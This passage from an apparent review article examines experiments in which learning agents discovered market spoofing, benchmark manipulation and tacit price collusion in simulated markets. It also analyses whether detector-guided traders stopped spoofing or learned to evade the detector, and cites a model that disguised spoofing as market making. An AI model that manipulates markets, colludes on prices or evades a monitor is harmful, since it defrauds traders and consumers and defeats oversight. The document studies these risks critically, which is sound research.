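- whether selling now would exceed its maximum loss
- whether it has unfilled orders
- whether the market has moved since it placed them

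Seven such conditions give at most 128 states, so the agent's value table had at most 768 entries. None of the conditions describes the balance of bids and asks, but the last one helps a would-be spoofer by indicating when a standing bid needs refreshing. The reward was the dollar gain or loss on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. Byrd trained each agent for ten simulated days, tested it for another ten, and repeated this ten times.

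Byrd first used two hand-written strategies to confirm that both honest trading and spoofing could make money with these states and actions, then compared four learning agents. The restricted agent could only buy at the going price, sell or do nothing. The unconstrained agent and the two guided agents had all six actions, but a spoofing detector influenced the guided agents' training.

| Trader | Mean detector score (0 to 1) | Mean daily profit | Mean daily result of an order-book trader |
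|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written, honest | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Hand-written, spoofing | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Restricted learner | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Unconstrained learner | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Guided by action reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |
| Guided by reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |

The last column leaves out the order-book trader closest to the exchange, which Byrd lists separately and which usually lost less.

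The unconstrained agent earned about 150 times as much as the restricted one. The $61,764 comes from runs with bids for 2,500 shares. Mean profit was $23,644 with bids for 750 shares and peaked at $120,997 with 1,500. At larger sizes, profit fell while the order-book traders' losses kept growing. Byrd suggests that the agent's rare but catastrophic losses came from fake bids that traded by accident. The detector score of 0.755 is an average over all sizes.

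Most of the money the victims lost went to bystanders. In the main comparison, when the agent was unconstrained, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day. The agent received less than 1% of that, and nearly all the rest went to the zero-intelligence and value traders, who never look at the book. These totals are the published per-trader averages multiplied by the number of traders in each group. Across all groups they sum to nearly zero, as they should in a market where one trader's gain is another's loss.

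This is the best evidence among these experiments that an agent can assemble a spoofing strategy from ordinary orders, but it is indirect. It consists of profits, detector scores and the losses of traders who read the order book. The paper includes no sample of the trained agent's orders.

The experiment also does not show which missing action kept the restricted agent from spoofing. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for governing AI in finance, summarises the result as an agent that could discover spoofing "so long as it could place and cancel limit orders". That is accurate, but the restricted agent could do neither. Since it could not leave a bid in the book, the experiment does not show whether a ban on cancelling alone would have been enough.

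### Training against a spoofing detector

To train the detector, Byrd ran a hand-written spoofer in the simulated market and cut every trader's activity into sequences of 20 orders and cancellations. This gave about 2.6 million sequences, of which 3.2% came from the spoofer. The final detector is a neural network that uses only whether each entry is an order or a cancellation and whether it is on the buy or sell side. On about 520,000 test sequences, it missed one spoofing sequence and wrongly flagged 36 others.

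Reward shaping uses the detector's score Θ to shrink the reward for a profitable sale:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

If the agent makes $1,000 on a sale and the detector gives its recent orders a score of 0.9, the agent learns as if it had made $100. It still earns the full $1,000 in the market, but the smaller training reward reinforces the pattern of orders much less.

Action reranking lowers the values of actions that the detector flags each time the agent chooses. For each possible action, the program adds the action to the agent's recent history, runs the detector on the result to get a score Θ, and multiplies the action's Q-table value by (1 − Θ) before computing the choice probabilities. For example, if two actions have values 3 and 2, Boltzmann exploration would normally choose the first 73% of the time. If the detector scores the first action at 0.9 and the second at 0, their values become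 0.3 and 2, and the chance of choosing the first falls to 15%.

The published formula has a flaw when values are negative. Multiplying −2 by 0.1 raises it to −0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to take a suspicious action that it expects to lose money. The paper does not discuss this case, and it may have been rare in practice.

Byrd concludes that the guided agents made good profits "without learning to spoof". Their detector scores were low and the catastrophic losses disappeared, which suggests that their behaviour really changed. If those losses came from fake bids that traded by accident, the guided agents probably left fewer of them exposed.

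The rest of the table is harder to reconcile with honest trading. The guided agents earned about 50 times as much as the restricted agent. The order-book traders lost around $85,000 each per day to the guided agents, nearly 50 times what they lost to the restricted agent. Occasional open spoofing can't explain much of this. The reranked agent's detector score was about 6% of the unconstrained agent's, but it earned $21,871, whereas 6% of the unconstrained agent's profit is only about $3,500.

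The detector may have missed some manipulation. It was trained on only one hand-written spoofer, with variations, and the guided agents trained against the same detector that later graded them. This could teach an agent to stop spoofing, or to spoof in a way that looks different. Since the detector ignores price and quantity, it cannot distinguish a bid for one share from a bid for 2,500. *The Agentic Regulator* cites another simulation in which a generative model learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit behaviour the detector recognises, and states that the paper equates spoofing with a high detector score. The guided agents did not spoof by that definition, but it excludes any spoofing the detector missed.

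An innocent explanation is also possible. The guided agents could place bids below the market price and wait for a seller, which is a normal way to buy cheaply. Neither honest comparison trader placed such bids (the restricted agent could not, and the hand-written strategy never did), so the paper has no estimate of what an honest trader could earn from them. These bids might also have cost the order-book traders money without any deception, because those traders react to a large bid whether or not the bidder wants it filled.

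Further tests could distinguish between these explanations. The innocent one would be more likely if most of the guided agents' bids traded, or if the agents seldom sold while they had a bid standing. If their profits collapsed once the order-book traders left the market, those profits probably came from influencing how those traders behaved.

No one seems to have replicated Byrd's result with deep learning yet. *The Agentic Regulator*, from December 2025, relies on the original experiment. Tsaknaki and colleagues used neural networks in 2026, but their market has no order book for an agent to spoof.

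### Manipulation that needs no misled traders

Learning agents have also found ways to move prices with real trades. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2022) studied benchmarks, published reference figures that other contracts use to determine payments. A trader who holds such a contract can profit overall by making losing trades that move the benchmark. For example, if a contract pays an extra $50 when the benchmark rises by a cent, overpaying by $30 on purchases that cause the rise is worthwhile.

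An earlier version, *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman, 2019), used only zero-intelligence strategies. The later work added manipulators that used deep reinforcement learning. Gu and colleagues cite the later work to show that such agents can find manipulative practices when profit is their only goal. The manipulator gave up some trading profit but gained more than that from the benchmark. The background traders were all zero-intelligence, so the scheme did not depend on anyone misreading the order book. Much of the cost falls on whoever holds the other side of the benchmark contract, who may not be trading in that market at all.

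Mizuta reached a similar result using a genetic algorithm instead of reinforcement learning in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020). The algorithm generates many candidate strategies, keeps the most successful, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next set. After 15 million simulated runs in a market with 900 artificial traders, it arrived at a strategy whose trades amplified rises and falls in the price. As in a pump-and-dump scheme, the trader profits from a price move it helped to create, although nobody spreads false news.

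As a control, Mizuta repeated the search in a market where the algorithm's trades had no effect on prices, as when a firm tests a strategy on historical data. The algorithm then found no manipulative strategy. Cartea and colleagues' argument about offline training predicts this result.

### Victims that cannot learn

The simulated victims in these experiments are easy targets because they cannot learn that a large bid just behind the best price tends to be cancelled. In Byrd's main comparison, a typical order-book trader lost three-quarters of a million dollars in a day and used the same trading rule the next morning, whereas a real firm would switch the program off. The belief learners in Gu and colleagues' market update their estimates, but always with the same formula, which counts a fake order for 200 units as 200 failed attempts to buy.

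Wang and colleagues gave the victims more scope to respond than the other researchers did. They offered the ordinary traders eleven strategies, seven of the zero-intelligence type and four with belief learning, and searched for stable mixtures in which no trader would gain by switching. With a spoofer in the market, fewer traders used belief learning, but in most settings some still did, because the order book remained useful even with fake orders in it.

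Another version of belief learning ignores orders at one chosen price level. Fake bids had the largest effect just behind the best bid, and traders lost little by ignoring that level when there was no spoofer. Ignoring it almost eliminated the price distortion in one test market. Once traders could choose this version, spoofing no longer significantly reduced their total gains. The spoofer could move its bids further from the best price, but it then earned less.

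Wang and colleagues also tested an exchange that hides the best one or two price levels on each side of the book. A spoofer then has to place its fake bids further out or guess the hidden prices. Hiding these levels made spoofing less common and left the ordinary traders better off in markets with small or moderate swings in the underlying value. Where the swings were large, the traders lost more from the missing information than they gained from less spoofing.

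Neither Gu and colleagues nor Byrd trained a spoofer against victims with defences like these. Such an agent might stop placing fake bids because they are no longer profitable, or it might learn to place them wherever the other traders still look.

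## Simulated markets in which Q-learning sellers raised prices

Every participant learns in the pricing experiments, unlike in most of the spoofing experiments. Calvano and colleagues built a market simple enough that a reader can calculate by hand how much the sellers could gain from high prices and how much from undercutting.

### The baseline market

Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 each to make. Customers value either product at 2, and they can also buy nothing, an option with value 0. The share of customers who buy from firm 1 follows a standard formula called logit demand:

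q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/μ) + e^((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and μ measures how different the products are. If μ were close to zero, nearly everyone would buy the cheaper product. At the baseline value of 0.25, a firm that charges slightly more than its rival loses only some of its customers. Firm 1's profit per round is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

A firm that raises its price earns more from each remaining customer but has fewer of them. With logit demand, the two effects balance when p − 1 = μ/(1 − q), where q is the firm's share of customers. If both firms price this way, each charges the competitive price of 1.473 and serves 47.1% of customers (0.25/(1 − 0.471) = 0.473). A single owner of both firms loses nothing when a customer switches between the two products, so its condition is p − 1 = μ/(1 − 2q), which gives a monopoly price of 1.925.

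| Situation | Own price | Rival's price | Own share of customers | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge the competitive price | 1.473 | 1.473 | 47% | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.925 | 36% | 0.338 |
| Firm undercuts the monopoly price | 1.66 | 1.925 | 62% | 0.412 |
| Rival undercuts the monopoly price | 1.925 | 1.66 | 22% | 0.201 |

The third row shows the best single undercut. It brings in an extra 0.074 for one round. Suppose the rival responds by charging the competitive price forever. With a discount factor γ, staying at the monopoly price is at least as good as undercutting if

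0.338/(1 − γ) ≥ 0.412 + 0.223γ/(1 − γ)

which simplifies to γ ≥ (0.412 − 0.338)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.39. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95. At that value, staying is worth about 6.75 and undercutting about 4.65, so the threat is much stronger than it needs to be. Even a single round at the competitive price would be enough of a deterrent, because it costs the undercutter 0.115, or 0.109 after discounting. A short price war can therefore sustain high prices in this market if the sellers learn to expect it.

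### How the sellers learned

The fifteen prices ran in equal steps from 1.43 to 1.97 and did not include the exact competitive or monopoly price. A memory of one round gave 15 × 15 = 225 possible states.

Both sellers used Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration, choosing a random price in round t with probability e^(−βt), so exploration fades faster when β is larger. Calvano and colleagues tried 100 values of β, up to 0.00002, combined with 100 values of the learning rate α between 0.025 and 0.25. They then closely studied the combination α = 0.15 and β = 0.000004, with which a seller still picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 rounds and 2% of the time after a million. Random choices alone update each entry in the Q-table about 20 times. The initial entries were the profits a seller would expect if its rival always chose at random.

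For each setting, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 independent sessions. A session ended when each seller's preferred price in all 225 states had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds, or after a billion rounds. Nearly all sessions converged. According to their online appendix, convergence took more than 1.5 million rounds on average in the setting they studied closely.

Each seller spends much of this time waiting for its rival's pricing to stabilize. Collusion is hard to learn while a rival chooses prices at random, because a rival that ignores past prices neither rewards restraint nor punishes undercutting. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, estimates that a seller that always explored could visit every entry in its Q-table 20 times in 67,500 rounds.

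### Profits after training

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The gain is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. For example, if both sellers charge 1.78, the tenth price on the list, each earns 0.3223, so the gain is (0.3223 − 0.2229)/(0.3375 − 0.2229), or 0.87. The sellers get most of the available gain at a price only two-thirds of the way from competitive to monopoly because profit changes little near the monopoly price.

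Across all 10,000 combinations of α and β, the average gain was between 0.70 and 0.90. It was 0.85 in the setting studied closely. In that setting, both sellers charged the same constant price in 28% of sessions and constant but different prices in 37%. The remaining sessions ended in repeating cycles of prices, usually two rounds long.

Sellers can earn high profits without making the best decisions, so Calvano and colleagues computed the best possible reply to each trained seller's final strategy. In about half the sessions, both sellers were making the best reply at the prices they charged. Over all sessions, the average loss from not making the best reply was 0.2%. The sellers seldom had best replies for all the states they did not normally reach.

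### The forced price cut

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one of two trained sellers to undercut the other for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies again.

Suppose both sellers have settled at 1.78, and one cheats by cutting its price. Its most profitable cut is to about 1.62, which raises its profit from 0.322 to about 0.354. In the next round, the rival cuts its price by 13% on average, to about 1.54, and the cheater charges about 1.56. The cheater now earns roughly 0.25, so it loses more than twice as much in this round as it gained in the one before. Prices then climb back to their old level, and the whole episode takes about six rounds. On average, cutting from 1.78 reduces the cheater's total discounted profit by 3% to 4%.

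According to the article, the punishment made such price cuts unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, but a table in its appendix gives 93.6% for the same setting.

After a very small cut, to 1.74, the cheater lowers its price by another 11% in the next round, and after a drastic cut, to 1.43, it raises its price by 9%. Either way it ends up near 1.55, just above the rival's new price. The rival's price in the previous round was still high, so a seller that expected no reaction would have had little reason to stay so far below 1.78. Calvano and colleagues argue that a punishment would push the price further down after a small cut, whereas a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point would not first move further away from it.

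A seller that remembers only one round cannot count how long a price war has lasted. Prices still recover because each pair of prices leads to another, and the sequence eventually returns to the original pair. In 92% of sessions, this happened from all 225 starting pairs. The sellers never learned the permanent punishment used in the calculation above. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a random price cut would have trapped two sellers that punished forever in a price war until further random moves got them out.

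Across the different values of α and β, harsher punishment went with higher profit (a correlation of 0.76). Calvano and colleagues take this as another sign of genuine collusion.

### Changes to the market and the sellers

When Calvano and colleagues removed the conditions for collusion, most of the extra profit disappeared. Sellers with no memory had a gain of 0.19. Part of that gain comes from the price list, because charging the listed price just above the competitive one already gives about 0.12.

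Lowering the discount factor γ had a similar effect. The gain fell steadily as γ decreased, reaching 0.16 at γ = 0.35, just below the threshold of 0.39. This pattern broadly fits the theory, but the decline began well above the threshold, and the gain rose slightly again at still lower values of γ. Calvano and colleagues think this happens because γ also affects how quickly new profits overwrite old estimates.

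Other changes left much larger gains:

| Market | Profit gain | Share of cases in which a forced price cut did not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.85 | 94% |
| Three sellers | 0.64 | 88% |
| Four sellers | 0.56 | 90% |
| Random demand, moderate swings | 0.80 | 88% |
| Random demand, larger swings | 0.70 | 84% |
| 100 possible prices | 0.70 | 99% |
| Memory of two rounds | 0.57 | 44% |
| Third seller enters and leaves at random | 0.57–0.58 | 43–45% |

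The economic effect of an extra seller is hard to separate from its effect on learning. A third seller expands each Q-table from 3,375 entries to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, but the sellers in the table above explored no longer than before. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, three sellers reached a gain of 0.75. Longer memory should in theory make collusion no harder, but it also enlarges the Q-table. With two remembered rounds, the Q-table is as large as with four sellers, and the gain drops to 0.57.

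The gain fell only gradually as the firms' costs diverged. When one firm's cost fell from 1 to 0.5, which would give it 66% of sales at competitive prices, the gain was 0.76, and when its cost was 0.25, the gain was 0.71. The less efficient firm benefited disproportionately. To maximize joint profit, it would have had to give up sales to its lower-cost rival, which had no way to compensate it.

The last two rows of the table don't fit the collusive explanation well. With a two-round memory or a seller that came and went, undercutting was profitable more often than not, yet the sellers still earned more than half of the extra profit. Effective punishment was therefore often not what kept prices up in those sessions. The results may instead reflect incomplete learning. This possibility also affects how to interpret the baseline.

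### Quantities, alternating moves and hidden prices

*Q-Learning Agents in a Cournot Oligopoly Model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008) had earlier studied Q-learning firms that choose how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rises. The firms produced less than the competitive quantity. The working-paper version of Calvano and colleagues' study put these firms' average profit gain at about 60%. However, firms without memory, which cannot punish rivals, held back output slightly more than firms with memory. Calvano and colleagues therefore suspect that Waltman and Kaymak's firms had simply failed to learn the competitive quantity.

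In Klein's model, two sellers of identical products take turns setting prices. Each price lasts for two rounds, and a seller reacts only to its rival's current price. In a 2018 draft of a paper published in 2021, Klein found that with six possible prices, profits were about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. Some pairs settled on a constant price, while others undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle restarted. With 12 or 100 possible prices, profits were higher and cycles were more common.

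Prices were high in both studies despite the different timing rules, so each result supports the other. But coordination may be easier in Klein's market, because a seller that raises its price must keep the new price long enough for the rival to see it and respond. Calvano and colleagues cite experiments in which people also cooperate readily under such rules, and they doubt that this commitment is realistic for software that can change a price at any moment.

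In all the versions described so far, sellers that react to past prices see them exactly. Real sellers may see only their own sales and not know whether a bad week came from a rival's secret discount or from weak demand. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring* (2021), the same four economists let Q-learning firms choose quantities and observe only the market price, which also varied with random changes in demand. The firms still learned to collude, given enough time. Low market prices set off price wars of limited length, whether the cause was cheating or a fall in demand, so firms were sometimes punished when they had done nothing wrong. This result partly answers the objection that collusion needs perfect information.

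### How long training would take in a real market

At one price change every ten minutes, a million and a half rounds of training would take almost 30 years. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, cite a report that the average price on Amazon changed that often in 2018. Frick notes that a round also has to last long enough for customers to respond and for the seller to see its profit, so ten minutes may be too short for many products.

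Calvano and colleagues reply first that prices rise long before training ends. Sellers that choose at random from this price list already charge more than the competitive price on average, but after adjusting for that, they still found that collusive profits appeared early and grew gradually.

Their second reply is that firms can train software in a simulator before using it. The researchers tested this by separating trained pairs and matching each seller with a new partner, with exploration switched off. The profit gain fell at once from 0.85 to about 0.20, so what a seller had learned with one partner helped little with another. The gain then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. When the sellers could explore again, it returned to 0.84.

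This only partly supports pre-training, because the new partner had learned by the same method in an identical market, which is about the most favourable change of partner possible. Bichler and colleagues cite Eschenbaum and others (2022), who found that collusion broke down when sellers moved from a training environment to a different market.

The third reply is that better algorithms learn faster. A seller using a Q-learning table learns nothing about a price of 1.74 from trying 1.78. A neural network can estimate profits for all prices at once, so each new observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. Frick credits Hettich (2021) with showing that this speeds up convergence in Calvano and colleagues' market, but considers it still too slow to be realistic.

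Frick himself used a method called soft actor-critic. Like the trader in Tsaknaki and colleagues' impact model, each seller had one neural network to estimate long-run value and another to choose its action. In Frick's simulation, the action was a price from a continuous range. The method keeps some randomness in its choices but can reduce it where its estimates are reliable. Each seller saw only market prices and its own profit.

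Some of Frick's pairs reached stable high prices in about 50,000 rounds. The following table converts the main results into calendar time:

| Learning method | Rounds | At one round an hour | At one round every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, setting studied closely | over 1,500,000 | over 170 years | over 28 years |
| Q-learning with Boltzmann exploration | under 400,000 | under 46 years | under 8 years |
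| Trained Q-learners with new partners | under 150,000 | under 18 years | under 3 years |
| Soft actor-critic | about 50,000 | about 6 years | about 1 year |

The extra speed came with less reliable results. One-round price cuts were unprofitable in only 36% of Frick's tests, compared with about 94% in the Q-learning baseline. When cuts were profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. As with Q-learning, nothing guarantees that several such sellers will converge when they learn together.

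Frick's sellers also maximised average profit per round instead of a discounted sum, which avoids a problem with short rounds. If a round lasts an hour and the discount factor is 0.95, a seller gives profit a day later only 29% of the weight of immediate profit, and profit a week later almost none. Few firms are that impatient, so a factor much closer to 1 would be more realistic. But Q-learning works poorly with such a factor, and Calvano and colleagues found that the profit gain eventually starts to fall as the factor rises.

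Fifty thousand rounds of training is short enough to matter commercially if demand responds quickly and the market stays stable for at least a year. However, Frick's market had two identical firms, constant unit costs and no randomness in demand, so his result does not show how long training would take in a changing market.

### When the sellers learn differently

In the baseline, both sellers run the same program with the same settings. Two copies of one program may coordinate, and therefore collude, more easily than two different programs. Calvano and colleagues raised this concern and, in their appendix, gave the two sellers different learning rates or different amounts of exploration. The gain fell only to between 0.77 and 0.82. Sellers that updated their tables more slowly than their rival earned more, and sellers that explored more earned less. This is a fairly mild test, because both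 programs were still Q-learners with the same memory and price list.

Bichler and colleagues paired different bandit algorithms, which learn from the profit of each price they try without tracking the rival's past prices. A large class of these algorithms, called "mean-based", almost never choose a price whose average profit so far is clearly lower than another's. Bichler and colleagues proved that mean-based algorithms converge to the competitive price or a neighbouring one in several standard markets, including symmetric ones with logit demand.

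One algorithm outside this class, upper confidence bound (UCB), did produce high prices. It favours prices that look profitable or that it has rarely tried. Two identical copies of UCB kept prices high, but when Bichler and colleagues paired UCB with a different algorithm, prices soon became competitive. Earlier work by Hansen and others (2021) suggests this is because identical UCB sellers tend to try the same prices at the same time. Each learns how profitable a high price is when its rival also charges it, but gets little evidence about undercutting.

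These results weaken the case that any pair of learning programs will raise prices. They provide less evidence about whether two different programs with memory could learn to punish each other, because these bandit algorithms do not track past prices. Bichler and colleagues cite a count of more than 130 companies selling pricing software in 2021, which suggests plenty of variety, but real competitors can still end up with identical programs by buying the same product.

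*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tests a more unusual pair with memory, and its result also supports the sceptics. It matched a seller run by a language model with a Q-learner that had already trained against another Q-learner. The pair never reached sustained collusion in ten runs, whether or not the Q-learner continued to learn. The language model tried to establish high prices, but the Q-learner did not respond. Each run lasted only 1,000 rounds, however, which is very little time for a Q-learner to adapt to a new partner.

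## Whether the high prices are collusion or incomplete learning

Researchers who agree that Q-learning sellers charge high prices still disagree about whether to call this collusion. According to the economist Joseph Harrington, firms collude only when a reward-punishment strategy keeps their prices high. Bichler and colleagues quote this definition but adopt a broader one from Abada and others (2024), which covers any persistent supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without being designed to, regardless of why prices stay high.

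Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a market small enough to show the difference. Two firms with no costs each charge either 0.5 or 2. Customers buy 3 units minus the lower of the two prices. They buy everything from the cheaper firm, or half from each if the prices are equal. A firm's profit is then:

| Own price | Rival charges 0.5 | Rival charges 2 |
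|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does, so it is the competitive price. Suppose each seller keeps one estimate per price, ignores future profits and always charges the price with the higher estimate. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it charged halfway towards the profit it earned. Both sellers start with estimates of 1.2 for the low price and 1.1 for the high one. In the first round, both charge the low price and earn 0.625, so their estimate for the low price falls to about 0.91. Both then switch to the high price, which now has the higher estimate, and earn 1. Their estimate for the high price drifts from 1.1 towards 1 but never falls to 0.91, so they keep charging the high price of 2.

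This is collusion under the broader definition but not under Harrington's, because the sellers keep no record of each other's prices and so cannot have a strategy of punishing price cuts.

Ordinary learning can still look like punishment. If someone forced one of these sellers to charge 0.5 for a round, the other would earn nothing. Its estimate for the high price would then fall from 1 to about 0.5, and it would cut its own price in the next round. A forced price cut is therefore a fair test for punishment only if the sellers have stopped learning.

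Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, who ran the original pricing simulations, accept that some high prices are not collusion in Harrington's sense. In *Algorithmic Collusion* (2023), they call collusion "spurious" when algorithms reach high prices in markets where genuine collusion is impossible by design or cannot be an equilibrium. They focus on how the amount and type of exploration determine whether the algorithms learn genuine or spurious collusion.

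### What a seller learns about prices it does not charge

The sellers in the two-price example get stuck at the high price because each learns only about the price it charges in each round. Their estimate for the low price comes from a round in which both charged it, so neither finds out that undercutting would earn 1.25. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) calls this kind of learning asynchronous and compares it with synchronous learning, in which a seller also works out what its other prices would have earned against the price its rival charged.

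With synchronous learning, both sellers in the same example instead keep charging the low price. After the first round, the estimate for the low price still falls to 0.91, but each seller also calculates that the high price would have earned nothing, so that estimate falls from 1.1 to 0.55. They would end up at the low price from any starting point, because it earns more whichever price the rival charges, by 0.25 if the rival charges 2 and by 0.625 if it charges 0.5. Both estimates move at the same speed, so the estimate for the low price eventually becomes the higher one and stays higher.

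Asker and colleagues found the same contrast in simulations, where synchronous learning led to competitive prices and asynchronous learning could lead to prices close to the monopoly level. Their market had 100 possible prices between 0.01 and 10, a unit cost of 2 and customers who all bought from the cheaper seller. Banchio and Mantegazza later proved that synchronous sellers in this market can only settle at about 2.03 or 2.13, the market's two competitive prices.

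This result has two limits. Asker and colleagues' working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Pricing* states it for sellers that ignore future profits. A synchronous seller also needs to know its rival's price and estimate how customers would have responded to a price it did not charge. Firms with good sales data may be able to do this roughly, but many sellers see only what they sold at the price they set.

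Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "seeming collusion" can come from too little exploration and does not require sophisticated algorithms. They simulated algorithms that operate batteries, presumably storing electricity when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. The algorithms quickly reached decisions that looked collusive, without communicating. Bichler and colleagues cite later work by Abada and others (2024), in which Q-learning sellers with enough random exploration did not collude.

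A comparison of two of the simulations supports this explanation. According to Banchio and Mantegazza, Asker and colleagues' sellers always chose the price with the highest estimate and never experimented. They could end up near the monopoly price even when they gave no weight to the future. Calvano and colleagues' sellers also learned asynchronously, but they explored for hundreds of thousands of rounds. When they gave little weight to the future, most of their extra profit disappeared. The two markets also differ in other ways, so exploration may not be the only cause.

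Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined the inner workings of Q-learning and, according to Bichler and colleagues, found no immediate reason to believe that it would easily lead to collusion. Even when a seller's Q-table has stopped changing, the seller may not have learned the consequences of undercutting.

### How independent learners fall into step

More experimenting seems an easy cure for this kind of ignorance, since a seller in the two-price market that tries the low price while its rival charges 2 immediately earns 1.25. Banchio and Mantegazza show why occasional experiments may not be enough. In their account, independent sellers go through a cycle:

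1. Both sellers charge 2. Each occasionally tries 0.5 at random and earns 1.25, so its estimate for the low price slowly rises.
2. One seller's estimate for the low price overtakes its estimate for the high price, and it switches.
3. The other seller now earns nothing at 2. Its estimate for the high price falls quickly, and it switches too.
4. Both earn 0.625 at the low price, so their estimates for it fall quickly.
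5. Neither has charged 2 often enough during the price war to learn how badly it does against a rival charging 0.5. Their estimates for the high price still mostly reflect the rounds in which both charged it, so both go back to 2.

The sellers experiment at different times and know nothing about each other, but their estimates rise and fall together because each one's profits depend on both prices. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. Prices fall after one seller undercuts and later recover, as they would under a reward-punishment strategy, even though the sellers have no memory of past prices.

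They calculated how much exploration would break the cycle in a game with the same structure. Alice and Bob each have $2 and can keep it or put it into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g between 1 and 2 before they split it equally. With g = 1.8, each ends up with $3.60 if both contribute and $2 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets $1.80 and the other $3.80, so keeping the money is always better for the individual. Two ε-greedy Q-learners are certain to learn this only if ε is at least

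1 − √((2 − g)/g)

The threshold is 18% when g = 1.2 and 67% when g = 1.8. It is higher when g = 1.8 because the gain from keeping the money is so small that the learners need many experiments to detect it. Researchers usually set ε at 10% or less. Below the threshold, some starting estimates still lead both players to keep their money, while others lead to cycles in which they contribute at least half the time.

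The proof assumes that both players start with identical estimates. Otherwise the estimates move chaotically, although simulations show similar average behaviour. The theorem also does not apply directly to Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, because the sellers there remember the previous round and explore less over time.

Episodes of high prices can also arise without Q-learning. In *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024), two firms estimate demand from past data using least squares and maximise only their current profit. Their prices converge to the competitive level in the long run, but before then both firms repeatedly jump to collusive prices and then cut them. An outsider who saw one of these episodes could not conclude that the firms had learned to collude.

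### Why prices lock in when experimentation ends

*Learning to Charge More* gives conditions under which high prices last forever, and its sellers do remember the previous round. They use Boltzmann exploration until a deadline and then always charge the price with the highest entry in their Q-table. Let π be a seller's profit when everyone charges the same high price, and γ its discount factor. All sellers keep charging the high price if, at the deadline, every seller's table meets two conditions:

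- The high price has the highest entry, both for the prices charged in the last exploratory round and for the case in which everyone has just charged the high price.
- In the latter case, no other price has an entry above π/(1 − γ), which is the value of earning π forever.

In the earlier two-firm example, π was 6 and γ was 0.9, so the limit is 60. Suppose that, after a round of high prices, a seller's entries are 58 for staying high and 55 for undercutting. The seller stays high, and the entry of 58 moves towards 60. The entry of 55 never changes, because a seller updates only the entries for prices it charges. It would stay at 55 even if the rival never reacted, in which case undercutting in every round would earn 9 each time and be worth 90.

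The proof does not depend on where the 55 came from. The seller may have learned that figure through a price war, or it may hardly ever have tried undercutting.

The paper then asks whether sellers can reach this point if every entry starts at zero. It considers a single path, on which every seller happens to choose the high price in every exploratory round. They never try undercutting, so its entry stays at zero and both conditions hold at the deadline. The probability of lock-in is therefore at least the product, over all exploratory rounds and all sellers, of

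1 / (1 + m e^(−y/β))

where m is the number of other prices, y measures the value the high price has built up by that round, and β controls how random the choices are. In the first two rounds, y is zero and each seller picks the high price with probability 1/(m + 1). With two sellers, two prices and two exploratory rounds, the bound is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. With fifteen prices, as in Calvano and colleagues' market, it cannot exceed 1 in 50,625.

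These numbers show that high prices can arise and last without communication or punishment. The competitive price can arise and last in the same way if it is profitable, so chance events during exploration can decide which price survives. The numbers do not estimate how often sellers lock in, because they count only one of many possible paths.

*Learning to Charge More* has a similar result for sellers that start with random tables, but it holds only if the learning rates over the exploratory rounds add up to less than 1/4. At the rate of 0.15 that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, the sum exceeds this limit after two rounds.

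Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when sellers explore for longer. Once they have tried undercutting many times, the entry for undercutting reflects what happened afterwards, and the second condition may hold because undercutting led to low profits. Calvano and colleagues' sellers had certainly tried undercutting, but often against a rival that was still choosing at random, so they may have learned little about how a rival with a settled strategy would respond.

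Locked-in sellers may or may not be ready to punish a deviation from the high price. Their tables can contain what the paper calls "naive collusion", which means charging the high price whatever happened in the previous round. This is not an equilibrium unless the high price is a competitive price, because undercutting would be profitable. The tables can also contain a rule to switch permanently to the competitive price after any deviation, or to drop to that price and then raise it again in steps. If nobody deviates, all these strategies produce the same constant price, so price records alone don't show which one the sellers are using.

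### Learners that compete, and a seller that never retaliates

Bichler and colleagues proved that mean-based algorithms reach competitive prices or neighbouring ones, which suggests that such lock-in is a weakness of particular algorithms. The highest possible price always does worse on average than some lower price, so the sellers stop using it. The same then happens to the next-highest price, and so on.

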